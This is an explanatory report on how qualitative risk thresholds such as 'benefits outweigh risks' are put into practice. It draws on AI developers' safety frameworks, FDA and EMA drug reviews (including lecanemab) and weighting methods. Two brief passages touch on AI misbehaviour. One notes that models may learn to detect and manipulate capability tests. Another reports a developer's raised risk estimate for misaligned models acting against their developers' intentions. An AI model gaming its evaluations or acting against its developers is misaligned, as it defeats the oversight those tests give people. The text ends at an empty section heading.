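# Operationalizing Qualitative Risk Thresholds in AI Deployment Decisions

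## What a qualitative risk threshold leaves undecided

A qualitative risk threshold is a condition for a decision, stated in words without a numerical cutoff. Common examples are "benefits outweigh risks", "significant effect" and "unacceptable risk". Legislators write such phrases into statutes, and regulators apply them to drugs and highways. Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) developers have also used them in their policies for deciding whether to release a new model. Operationalizing a threshold means specifying the evidence, comparison, rule and decision-maker that determine whether a case meets it.

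In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Under its policy, the company may release the model only if "benefits substantially outweigh risks". Its analysts expect that over the next year defenders would use the model to prevent 60 serious break-ins, and attackers who get around its safeguards would use it to carry out 50. They also estimate that attackers could carry out 40 of those 50 with a rival's model that is already on the market.

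The first reviewer subtracts the 40 because holding the model back would not stop them. She compares 60 with 10 and approves. The second reviewer counts all 50 because he does not think a rival's carelessness excuses his own company's, and he does not consider the surplus of 60 over 50 substantial. He also notes that most of the prevented break-ins would have hit large firms with security staff, while most of the new ones would hit small hospitals, and he votes no. Both reviewers accept the same figures and apply the phrase as written.

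### Risk and residual risk

In safety work, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with the broader definition in general management standards, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives and can include opportunities. Thresholds for drugs, projects and AI models mostly concern risk in the safety sense.

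Inherent risk is the risk before anyone takes precautions, and residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. The 50 break-ins in the example are residual risk because they include only those by attackers who get past the safeguards. The first reviewer's 10 is marginal risk, which is the amount the model adds to what would happen without it.

### Where these thresholds apply

A company may sell a new drug in the United States only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "safe and effective" for its intended use. *Characterizing FDA's Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment throughout the Medical Product Life Cycle* (2019), a Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy background paper for a public meeting, reports that the agency has interpreted those words to mean that benefits outweigh risks. FDA reviewers set out their reasoning in a structured written framework.

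Before a US federal agency builds a highway or permits a mine, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires it to determine whether the project is among the "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". If so, the agency must prepare a detailed environmental impact statement. It may still approve a harmful project, provided it has studied and disclosed the harm.

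A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and how it decides on development and release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, more than a dozen leading developers have published one after signing the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from a 2024 international summit. Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that deal with them, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

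### Balancing, ceiling and trigger thresholds

A balancing threshold compares benefits with risks. The FDA's reading of "safe and effective" is one example. Another is in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which the company commits to explaining whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits".

A ceiling threshold limits risk no matter how large the benefits are. Anthropic's earlier policy included such a ceiling, committing the company to safeguards that would bring its models' absolute risk down "to acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The change matters in practice because a model with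 high risks and very high benefits fails a ceiling test but can pass one that weighs risks against benefits.

A trigger threshold starts further review or stronger safeguards without settling the decision itself. The phrase "significantly affecting" in the environmental statute is an example. Safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that call for more safeguards or review. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found these thresholds in nine company policies.

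A threshold's wording does not always show what kind it is. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers will not release a model that crosses a capability threshold, while others add stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. Because the same capability level can have different consequences at different companies, readers can classify a threshold only by checking what happens when a model crosses it.

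### The questions a procedure must answer

The reviewers in the hypothetical case disagreed about the baseline, who bears the harm, and how large a surplus must be to count as "substantial". A full procedure has to settle these points and several more.

1. Which benefits and harms count? Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms elsewhere, so a modest rise in fraud would presumably never enter the comparison. The benefits side can be much wider. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, a document setting out the risks of its models and the reasons for its decisions, and one of these reports has a section on the benefits of the company's operating at the frontier of AI at all. There is also the matter of adding up. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have no settled way to combine economic damage, deaths and violations of rights, or to decide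 whether one unacceptable risk should sink the whole model.

2. For whom? A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects. Even there, as the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy observes, patients, doctors, manufacturers and regulators may tolerate different amounts of risk. With AI the victim of a misuse may never have touched the model.

3. Against what baseline? Developers variously compare a new model with human performance, with an earlier state of the world, with their own previous model or with competitors' models, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They warn that if each release only has to add little to the last, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. The baseline also has to be the same for benefits and harms. Suppose defenders could have prevented 48 of the 60 break-ins with the rival's product. The first reviewer's comfortable 60 against 10 then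 becomes 12 against 10.

4. On what strength of evidence? The FDA relies on "adequate and well-controlled studies". AI developers sometimes have much less to go on. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined Anthropic's finding that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic rested the finding mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. A procedure should also fix whether missing evidence counts for or against release.

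5. By what margin? Benefits can "outweigh" risks by a hair. "Substantially" asks for more, but gives no amount. Ceilings need a margin as well, because the measurement may be wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one, to allow for such things as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out.

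6. Who decides? At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final determination. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

7. What do they record? Had the company in the example written down only "approved, benefits substantially outweigh risks", nobody could later discover that the approval hung on subtracting 40 break-ins. Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, including the reasoning on benefits, with some passages removed from the public version.

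The answers to these questions affect one another. A strict evidence requirement may matter little if the decision-maker can choose the baseline afterwards, and a demanding margin is easy to meet if harms to outsiders do not count.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have studied a closely related choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) distinguishes the two only by when the law's content is determined. Legislators write a rule if they list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. If they merely forbid the release of hazardous substances, they have written a standard, and a court will decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

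Rules and standards differ in degree. Kaplow imagines that everyone knows the courts will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous various substances are. The standard then works almost exactly like a rule that incorporated the study, even though its wording is unchanged. Operationalizing a qualitative threshold largely works the same way. The wording stays the same, while guidance, tests and earlier decisions settle more of what it means before the next case arises.

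Timing affects cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so rules are worth creating where the same situation comes up often. Its examples include dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Thousands of small businesses handle them and could not each study the effects of disposal, so it is better for a regulator to do the study once and publish the permitted methods. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the study may be wasted.

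AI releases fall between these examples. Each new model differs from the last, which favours using a standard for the final decision. But some questions come up at every release, such as whether the model helps novices make weapons, and a company can decide in advance how it will answer them.

A rule can be more sensitive to the facts than a standard. A judge applying a standard is free to consider everything but has limited time and money to do so. Kaplow points out that tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked to name an appropriate payment.

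Kaplow's analysis also needs adjusting for approvals. He notes that when the law governs future conduct, as with a licence, the answer comes before the act anyway. A drug company, for example, learns whether its drug counts as "safe and effective" before selling it. A developer applying its own safety framework is even further from Kaplow's basic case, because it interprets the words that govern its own conduct. Vagueness then causes the developer little difficulty and mostly hinders outsiders who want to predict or check the decision.

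### Why drafters choose vague words

One reason drafters keep thresholds qualitative is that they cannot foresee every case. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein 1995) discusses the complaint that rules are too crude to cover the variety of human affairs, and defends leaving some law to be made when it is applied. Anthropic's record partly supports this. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict relative to the real concern. In the same revision it replaced a fixed sixfold buffer in its testing method with more general requirements, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The FDA also chose a qualitative framework for its flexibility,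 while leaving room for quantitative evidence.

Vague words also help people to agree. In September 2026 US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A senator who wants developers to withhold dangerous models and one who wants them only to run more tests could both vote for "reasonable steps". Whoever applied the phrase would then have to settle their dispute. Specific rules can also make compromise easier. Sunstein argues that one advantage of rules is that people who disagree on much else can accept them as law, just as drivers with different views of liberty obey the same speed limit.

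The remaining reason to leave a threshold vague is that a vague threshold is harder to game. Kaplow observes that specificity can be a problem in tax law because people who know exactly where the line is can arrange their affairs to stay just outside it. If a developer had to add safeguards whenever a model scored above 80 percent on a named test, it could train the model to score 79. Anthropic adds that models themselves may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Under a vaguer threshold, an evaluator can disregard a suspicious-looking score. However, this protection depends on the evaluator's independence, since a developer that judges its own case has no need to game the wording.

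### Unpredictability and discretion

People who cannot tell how much care a standard demands may take too much or too little. Kaplow describes this problem in negligence law, where slightly more care can free someone from a large liability. Uncertainty about the required level therefore tends to produce too much care. The usual example is a doctor who orders needless tests for fear of a lawsuit. But very great uncertainty can lead to too little care. A legal duty to take "reasonable steps" in AI development could plausibly lead cautious developers to take too much care and reckless ones too little.

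Qualitative thresholds also leave developers discretion, which is probably the larger problem in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for actions as serious as pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The review acknowledges that such wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders little to assess before a risk materializes. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, similarly found that even the newer and fuller frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

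Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk in high-stakes settings from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. The labels show that the estimate rose, but not by how much, or how much further it could rise before the benefits no longer justified the risk.

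## Recording the judgment in drug approval

The FDA reads "safe and effective" as a threshold that balances benefits against risks. This reading depends on the word "safe", which neither the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act nor the regulations define. *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), the FDA's plan for the procedure it now uses, starts from the fact that all drugs can cause adverse effects. A limit on risk alone would therefore rule out nearly every medicine.

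Effectiveness is a separate condition, and the company must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the label claims. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug companies, describes the current procedure. The agency may accept greater risk or uncertainty under this procedure for a serious disease with few treatments, but only if the drug has met the evidence standard for effectiveness.

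The FDA weighs benefits and risks across the whole population the label covers. It may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly accept, for example if most patients would gain little and doctors could not identify the few who would gain more. For some products, it also counts harm to people who are not patients. With opioid painkillers, this includes misuse by others who obtain the pills.

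In 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to adopt a structured framework for these assessments, but specified that the criteria for approval would not change. Reviewers had to set out their reasoning in a standard form. The agency had begun work on such a framework in 2009, partly because outsiders found its published reviews hard to follow. Staff re-examined difficult past decisions and interviewed the reviewers. They grouped the considerations that had mattered to the reviewers in a table, then tried the table on six applications under review.

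### The Benefit-Risk Framework

The table has four main rows.

- **Analysis of condition.** Reviewers describe how the disease affects patients, how it progresses and how many people have it. A side effect that is tolerable in a cancer drug may be unacceptable in a preventive medicine for healthy people.
- **Current treatment options.** Here reviewers set the baseline by describing how well existing treatments work and which patients cannot use them. The multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri shows how much this can matter. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2005 after doctors linked it to a rare and often fatal brain disease. The FDA let it return in 2006 under restricted distribution, largely because it worked better than the alternatives and patients testified that they would accept the danger.
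- **Benefit.** Reviewers report the size of the effect, its statistical uncertainty and how long it lasts. They also consider whether the trial measured something that matters to patients, and whether a modest average conceals a few people who gained a great deal.
- **Risk and risk management.** Reviewers record how severe, likely and reversible each harm is, and how confident they are that the drug caused it. They then consider what warnings, monitoring or limits on distribution could achieve. What the FDA weighs is therefore close to residual risk. In the 2013 design, risk and risk management had separate rows.

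Each row has two columns. Under "evidence and uncertainties", reviewers enter facts, gaps in the data and the assumptions they made to fill those gaps. Under "conclusions and reasons", they explain what they think the evidence means for the decision. For example, they would enter in the first column that 3 percent of trial patients developed symptoms, and in the second their opinion that doctors can manage those symptoms with regular scans. The FDA describes the conclusions as "subjective interpretation of the evidence". Keeping the two apart lets a reader accept the facts and still dispute the interpretation.

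In a final row, reviewers combine everything into an overall conclusion. The FDA lists considerations for this row too, such as whether harms arrive soon after treatment starts while benefits take years, and whether the patients most likely to suffer harm are also the most likely to benefit. Nearly all of this guidance concerns whether a factor counts for or against approval, and reviewers have to decide how much weight to give it. For example, an unmet medical need counts in favour of approval, while a good alternative treatment counts against it. The agency considered numerical weights but chose not to rely on them, and it acknowledges that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment".

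The procedure has changed little since. In 2019 the FDA's drug center introduced a new review template with the framework in its executive summary. The 2023 guidance made only minor revisions to a 2021 draft, according to *FDA finalizes guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The FDA lists that October 2023 version on its website.

### A worked case: lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 because the drug cleared amyloid plaques, an effect the agency thought reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Full approval followed in July, after the trial Study 301 tested whether the drug slowed patients' decline. Researchers gave about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's either lecanemab or a placebo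 every two weeks for 18 months. They measured decline on the CDR-SB, a dementia scale from 0 to 18 where higher scores mean greater impairment.

The main danger is amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are swelling or bleeding in the brain that shows up on scans. People with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant face the highest risk, and they made up 16 percent of the patients on lecanemab.

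The FDA's *Approval Package* (2023) includes a prose summary called the integrated assessment. Its contents fit under the framework's headings as follows, with the overall judgment in bold.

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Progressive loss of memory and daily function; average survival of 4 to 8 years after a dementia diagnosis; about 6.7 million Americans aged 65 and over affected | Urgent need for effective treatments |
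| Current treatments | Four older drugs with modest benefits, which may not slow the disease; one other anti-amyloid antibody with accelerated approval | Particular need for drugs that slow, halt or prevent the disease |
| Benefit | Scores worsened by 0.45 points less than on placebo (27% less), or 0.39 points (25%) in the FDA's own analysis population; no benefit on this scale in two-copy patients, but favourable trends on others | A "clinically meaningful" slowing of decline; probably some benefit in two-copy patients, of uncertain size |
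| Risk | ARIA in 21% on lecanemab and 9% on placebo; ARIA with symptoms in 3% and 0.2%; brain hemorrhage over 1 cm in 0.7% and 0.1%; among two-copy patients, ARIA in 45% and 22%; three deaths in which the drug may have played a part | ARIA usually causes no symptoms, and those that occur are usually mild or moderate, but serious cases happen |
| Risk management | Most swelling began within the first seven doses; it cleared within 17 weeks in 81% of cases and eventually in all | Labeling and monitoring can manage ARIA; the label needs a boxed warning and advice to test for ApoE4 first; the company must run further studies |
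| Overall | | **"There are no safety issues that preclude approval."** |

The reviewers do their weighing in that last sentence. Everything before it is either a fact or a conclusion about the benefits or the risks alone. In the integrated assessment, the reviewers never compare the 0.45 points directly with the hemorrhages or write that the benefits outweigh the risks. Their wording is closer to a test of whether the harm stays below a limit, but they do not indicate how much harm would have stopped the drug. A reader could not work out from this record whether the FDA would still have approved the drug if large hemorrhages had occurred in 2 percent of patients instead of 0.7 percent.

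The decision also depends heavily on the judgment that the effect is "clinically meaningful". In the integrated assessment, the reviewers support this judgment with consistent results on other scales, in most subgroups and on biological markers. These results are good evidence that the effect is real, but weaker evidence that a patient or a relative would notice a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

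The factual side of the record is much stronger, and the reviewers are open about its gaps. They compared the death rate among patients on lecanemab, 6.9 per 1,000 person-years, with 133.8 for Americans with Alzheimer's, but warned that the national figure includes people at later stages of the disease. They also could not determine whether lecanemab is more dangerous for people who already have amyloid in the walls of their brain's blood vessels, a condition that doctors cannot reliably diagnose. The FDA approved the drug with such questions unanswered and ordered studies to address them. One will follow patients until January 2035, with a final report due a year later.

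In its meeting slides, the FDA asked outside advisers to vote on whether Study 301 had verified the drug's clinical benefit, but only to discuss the balance of benefit and risk.

### The European effects table

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the European Union, and the European Commission then makes the legally binding decision. The EMA's committee for human medicines also applies a balancing threshold. The reasoning it published in the past could be very limited. *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017), a presentation by an EMA official, gives the example of the cancer drug Taxotere. In 1995 the committee explained its approval by stating that the application contained sufficient data on safety and efficacy.

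In 2009 the EMA began a project to improve on this. EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* gives the aim as assessments that are more consistent, more transparent and "easier to audit". The project team adapted a general method for making decisions called PrOACT-URL, after the initials of its headings. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) divides it into 12 steps:

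- **Problem.** (1) Describe the drug, the disease, the unmet need and who has to decide what. (2) Identify whether the difficulty lies mainly in uncertainty, in conflicting objectives or in both.
- **Objectives.** (3) State the purpose of the assessment. (4) Choose the favourable and unfavourable effects that count, and define how to measure each.
- **Alternatives.** (5) List the options, which may include different doses or a restricted approval.
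- **Consequences.** (6) Show how each option performs on each effect, in an effects table.
- **Trade-offs.** (7) Judge the balance and give the rationale.
- **Uncertainty.** (8) Report the uncertainty about the effects. (9) Explain how it changes the balance.
- **Risk tolerance.** (10) Consider what should make the decision-maker more or less willing to accept risk for this product, such as the rarity of the disease. (11) Report how this affected the result.
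- **Linked decisions.** (12) Check the decision against similar past ones and consider the precedent it sets.

The EMA has included the effects table in its assessment reports on new drugs since early 2015. It published the first that June, for lenvatinib, a thyroid cancer drug tested on 261 patients against 131 on placebo. These are the main entries, as Kouroumalis reproduces them:

| Effect | Placebo | Lenvatinib | Uncertainties and strength of evidence |
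|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression or death | 3.6 months | 18.3 months | Consistent and significant effect |
| Median overall survival | Not estimable | Not estimable | Patients switching from placebo to the drug confounded the data |
| Severe high blood pressure | 3.8% | 42.9% | Further safety data support the link |
| Severe liver events | 1% | 10.7% | The chosen dose often had to be reduced or interrupted |
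| Treatment-related deaths | 0% | 2.3% | Low numbers |

A reader can take in the main benefits and harms in under a minute, with results for drug and placebo in the same units and the uncertainties about each effect beside it. In the FDA's lecanemab summary, the same kind of information takes up several pages of prose.

Much depends on which effects the assessors include. The EMA's project team recommended listing only those that appreciably change the balance of benefits and risks. Kouroumalis describes a table for an arthritis drug that listed sustained remission and sustained low disease activity as separate benefits. Since anyone in remission also meets the definition of low disease activity, the table counted the same patients twice. Another table listed survival as a benefit and deaths as a harm. Such mistakes are easy to spot in a table but might go unnoticed in prose.

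Assessors who piloted the effects table rated it on a scale from −2 to 2, giving it 1.1 for improving clarity but only 0.4 for not oversimplifying. Some commented that it did not help them reach a decision, that the choice of effects was up to the individual assessor, and that it did not reflect how the committee interpreted the data.

The last of these criticisms points to the main advantage of the FDA's format, which is that it puts the evidence and the conclusions in one place. An effects table has no column for conclusions, so lenvatinib's table doesn't show how seriously the assessors took the high blood pressure seen in 43 percent of patients. The table also leaves out the disease and the other treatments. EMA assessors cover the medical context, the importance of the effects and the trade-offs in the surrounding text.

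An assessor who followed all 12 steps of PrOACT-URL would have to explain how tolerant of risk the decision-maker was and whether the decision fits with earlier ones. The FDA's framework has no row for either. The FDA did plan to collect its completed frameworks as a set of precedents, which would help reviewers look up earlier cases but would not require them to explain a departure from one.

A table of effects can also contain judgments that look like data. In the EMA's hypothetical example for the lupus drug belimumab, most rows give trial results. But one row, whose unit is "judgement", scores the potential for tumours and serious infections at 100 for placebo, 90 for a low dose and 0 for a higher dose, where 100 is best.

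### The same trial in Europe

The EMA's committee also assessed lecanemab using Study 301, and recommended refusing approval in July 2024. Scores had worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo (EMA, 2024), the same 0.45-point difference that the FDA had found clinically meaningful. The committee called the difference small and concluded that it did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects.

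The company asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding patients with two copies of ApoE4. Without those 274 people, the difference in scores rose to 0.53 points. Brain swelling occurred in 8.9 percent of the remaining lecanemab patients, compared with 12.6 percent of the full group. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for this narrower population.

These two sets of figures do not establish that the committee's threshold lay between them, because other things had also changed. The committee now required a controlled access programme and scans before certain doses, and it had heard from patients, carers and doctors. The public explanation does not separate the effect of the better figures from that of the new conditions.

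The agencies also treated two-copy patients differently. The FDA kept them in the approved population and relied on a boxed warning and a genetic test, leaving the choice to patients and their doctors. The EMA's committee excluded them from the approved population.

### How often the two agencies agree

Disagreements like this are unusual among drugs submitted to both agencies. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), a team of FDA and EMA officials, compared decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies' initial decisions matched in 91 percent of cases, according to Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions*. After companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination, the figure was 98 percent, according to Paquet's summary of the study.

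According to RAPS's *EMA and FDA historically agree*, the FDA at first declined a drug that the EMA approved in eight cases, and the reverse happened in one. In the end, the agencies still disagreed on only two drugs, both of which the EMA had approved: the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease.

Most disagreements between the EMA and FDA arose because the agencies drew different conclusions about efficacy from the same data, or because they had received different data. Some of the data differed because more companies applied to the FDA first, as DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EMA, FDA Analysis Shows High Degree of Alignment in Drug Approvals* notes.

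Regulators who approve most applications will agree often whatever their reasoning, so an agreement rate of 91 percent is weak evidence on its own of a shared threshold. Suppose one regulator approves 92 of every 100 applications and another approves 99, and each picks its refusals at random. Both approve in 0.92 × 0.99, or about 91.1 percent of cases, and both refuse in another 0.1 percent, so they agree about 91 percent of the time by chance. To show more than chance agreement, a study would have to find that the agencies tend to refuse the same drugs.

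Companies also choose which drugs to submit. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*, counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. A missing approval often means that nobody applied, which may explain why these counts suggest far more disagreement than Kashoki and colleagues found. RAPS reports on a study of drugs for rare diseases in which 86.3 percent of the products without EMA approval had no European application and 13.7 percent had failed over benefit and risk.

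Agencies can approve the same drug but differ on the analysis or on which patients should receive it. Kim and colleagues, in *FDA first to global follow-on*, examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through expedited routes. In 19 of 28 later EMA approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis. According to RAPS, the parts compared were the main outcome, the target population and the data cutoff date. Al-Faruque (2025) describes a comparison of 263 drugs approved by the FDA, the EMA and the Swiss regulator, in which the FDA more often approved a drug for a broader population than the trials had covered. A simple tally of eventual approvals would count lecanemab as a match if the Commission followed the EMA's recommendation, even though the FDA and the EMA disagreed about two-copy patients.

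The FDA and EMA may also agree for reasons largely unrelated to how they record their judgments. Their specialists meet in joint expert groups, which the EMA thinks may be bringing the agencies' regulatory science closer. Two committees with similar training and the same trial data could reach the same answer even if each wrote as little as the EMA's committee did about Taxotere in 1995.

A better test of the records would remove the final conclusion from completed assessments and ask experienced reviewers who had not worked on the drugs to predict the decisions. The sample would need plenty of refusals and close cases, since anyone can score well on a list of approvals by always guessing yes. A reviewer with the full trial results for lecanemab could reasonably have predicted either the FDA's approval or the EMA's first refusal.

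## Weighting benefits against harms

When the FDA's reviewers approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, they did not state how much slowing of patients' decline would make up for one brain hemorrhage. Weights express such trade-offs as numbers. Once a decision-maker has set a weight for every benefit and harm, anyone with the same figures can repeat the calculation of whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

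According to Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math*, a group of large drug companies pressed the FDA for more than a decade to adopt a quantitative formula for weighing benefits against risks, and the agency made changes but kept its basic method. Chaudhuri and Lo argue that when nobody knows how a regulator weighs the factors, groups that dislike a decision can easily criticize it.

### Multi-criteria decision analysis

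Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a method for comparing options that differ in several ways at once. Analysts list the effects that matter and convert each option's result on each effect into a score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the option's score on the first effect, w₁ is the weight of that effect, and all the weights add up to 1. Harms are scored in reverse, so a drug with fewer side effects gets a higher score. The option with the highest total, V, ranks first.

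The main difficulty is choosing the weights. An assessor cannot sensibly say how important infections are without knowing how many are at stake. In swing weighting, assessors therefore compare specific changes. They imagine a treatment with the worst result on every effect and choose the one effect they would most like to move from worst to best. They give that change, or swing, 100 points and score the other swings in proportion. Analysts then divide each score by the total to get the weights. *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis*, a literature review, found swing weighting in 18 of 22 benefit-risk studies.

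### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is comparing a new psoriasis drug with an existing one. Both drugs clear the skin and relieve joint pain in some patients, and both can cause serious infections and nausea. The figures here are invented.

| Effect | Worst to best | Existing drug (score) | New drug (score) | Swing points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear skin | 0% to 50% | 20% (40) | 40% (80) | 100 | 0.50 |
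| Relief from joint pain | 0% to 40% | 20% (50) | 30% (75) | 30 | 0.15 |
| Serious infection | 10% to 0% | 1% (90) | 6% (40) | 60 | 0.30 |
| Nausea | 40% to 0% | 10% (75) | 20% (50) | 10 | 0.05 |

The totals are:

- New drug: (0.50 × 80) + (0.15 × 75) + (0.30 × 40) + (0.05 × 50) = 65.75
- Existing drug: (0.50 × 40) + (0.15 × 50) + (0.30 × 90) + (0.05 × 75) = 58.25

The new drug wins by 7.5 points. If the assessors worry more about infections, they might raise the swing points for that row and leave the others alone. The two drugs tie at about 62.4 when that row reaches 90 swing points, which corresponds to a weight of 0.39 instead of the original 0.30. This is the flipping point, above which the existing drug wins.

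The flipping point is easier to judge as an exchange rate between infections and clear skin. Fifty more patients per hundred with clear skin are worth 100 points, or 2 each. Ten fewer serious infections per hundred patients are worth 60 points, or 6 each. The original weights therefore treat one serious infection as being as bad as three patients missing out on clear skin. At the flipping point, one infection is as bad as 4.5 patients missing out. A doctor or patient can say whether a number above or below 4.5 seems right without knowing what swing weighting is.

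By the same arithmetic, the weight of each infection depends on the range of the scale. If the analysts had set the infection scale from 20 percent to 0 and the assessors had still given it 60 points, each infection would have counted for only 1.5 patients with clear skin. Assessors using the method properly would double the points because the swing had doubled.

### Disputes over the weights

The totals in the example have two decimal places, but they depend on someone's judgment that infections deserve 60 points rather than 50 or 95. Critics call this false precision. The standard reply is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the weights and report where the answer changes. *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine* applies this method to arthritis treatments containing sinomenine, a plant compound. A combination treatment beat sinomenine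 alone when benefits carried 60 percent of the weight, and the result changed once they carried less than 40 percent. The researchers concluded that their weights were reasonable, but their analysis is better evidence that the weights did not need to be exact. A result can survive a 20-point change even if most patients would reject the original weights.

Varying one weight at a time can also make a result look more robust than it is. In the psoriasis example, the weight on infections has to rise from 60 points to more than 90 to change the result if the other weights stay fixed. If the assessors also cut the weight on clear skin from 100 points to 80, the weight on infections only has to exceed 74.

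A harder problem is that the same people can give different weights when asked differently. Fedyaeva and colleagues interviewed 25 healthcare decision-makers in Russia twice, a week apart, about ten criteria for judging drugs for rare diseases. They used swing weighting and also asked participants to rate each criterion separately on a ten-point scale. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* reports that the two methods produced different rankings. Separate ratings don't account for the range of results, which may explain some of the difference. But a company that could choose a method after seeing both rankings could pick whichever gave the answer it wanted.

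*A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, a procedure for drug companies, reports that staff found it hardest to attach numbers to benefits and risks, and that there is no clear consensus on how best to do so. It also gives the main reply to people who would rather not use weights, which is that they already weigh benefits and risks informally. Writing the weights down lets colleagues find out, for instance, that they disagree only about how much weight to give infections.

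Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, recommend the method to other regulators because it is logical, transparent and auditable, and write that the FDA and EMA have embraced it. "Embraced" seems too strong for ordinary drug approvals, where the FDA still relies on the qualitative table and the EMA on an effects table without weights. An auditor could check the scores and addition in an MCDA, but checking the weights would require evidence of what the people affected prefer.

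### Maximum acceptable risk

Researchers can get such evidence from a discrete-choice experiment. They show each participant several pairs of hypothetical treatments and ask which treatment in each pair the participant would choose. For example, one treatment might offer more weight loss with a higher risk of death, and the other less of both. The researchers infer the weights from the pattern of choices, so participants don't have to state them.

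To estimate how much participants value each feature of a treatment from their choices, researchers assume that each treatment has a value, U, made up of the values of its features. In a common version of this model, the probability of choosing treatment A over treatment B is 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)). The probability is 50 percent if the treatments have equal value and about 88 percent if A's value is 2 units higher. A computer then finds the feature values that best fit all the participants' choices.

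Maximum acceptable risk is the risk at which a treatment's harm exactly cancels its benefit. Suppose patients' choices imply that each percentage point of weight loss adds 0.2 units of value and each 1-in-10,000 risk of death subtracts 0.5. A device that takes off 10 percent of body weight adds 2 units, and a 4-in-10,000 risk of death subtracts 2, so the maximum acceptable risk for that device is 4 in 10,000. Researchers can also calculate the smallest benefit that would justify a given risk. If the risk of death is 2 in 10,000, patients need to lose at least 5 percent of their weight for the device to be worthwhile.

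### The obesity device survey

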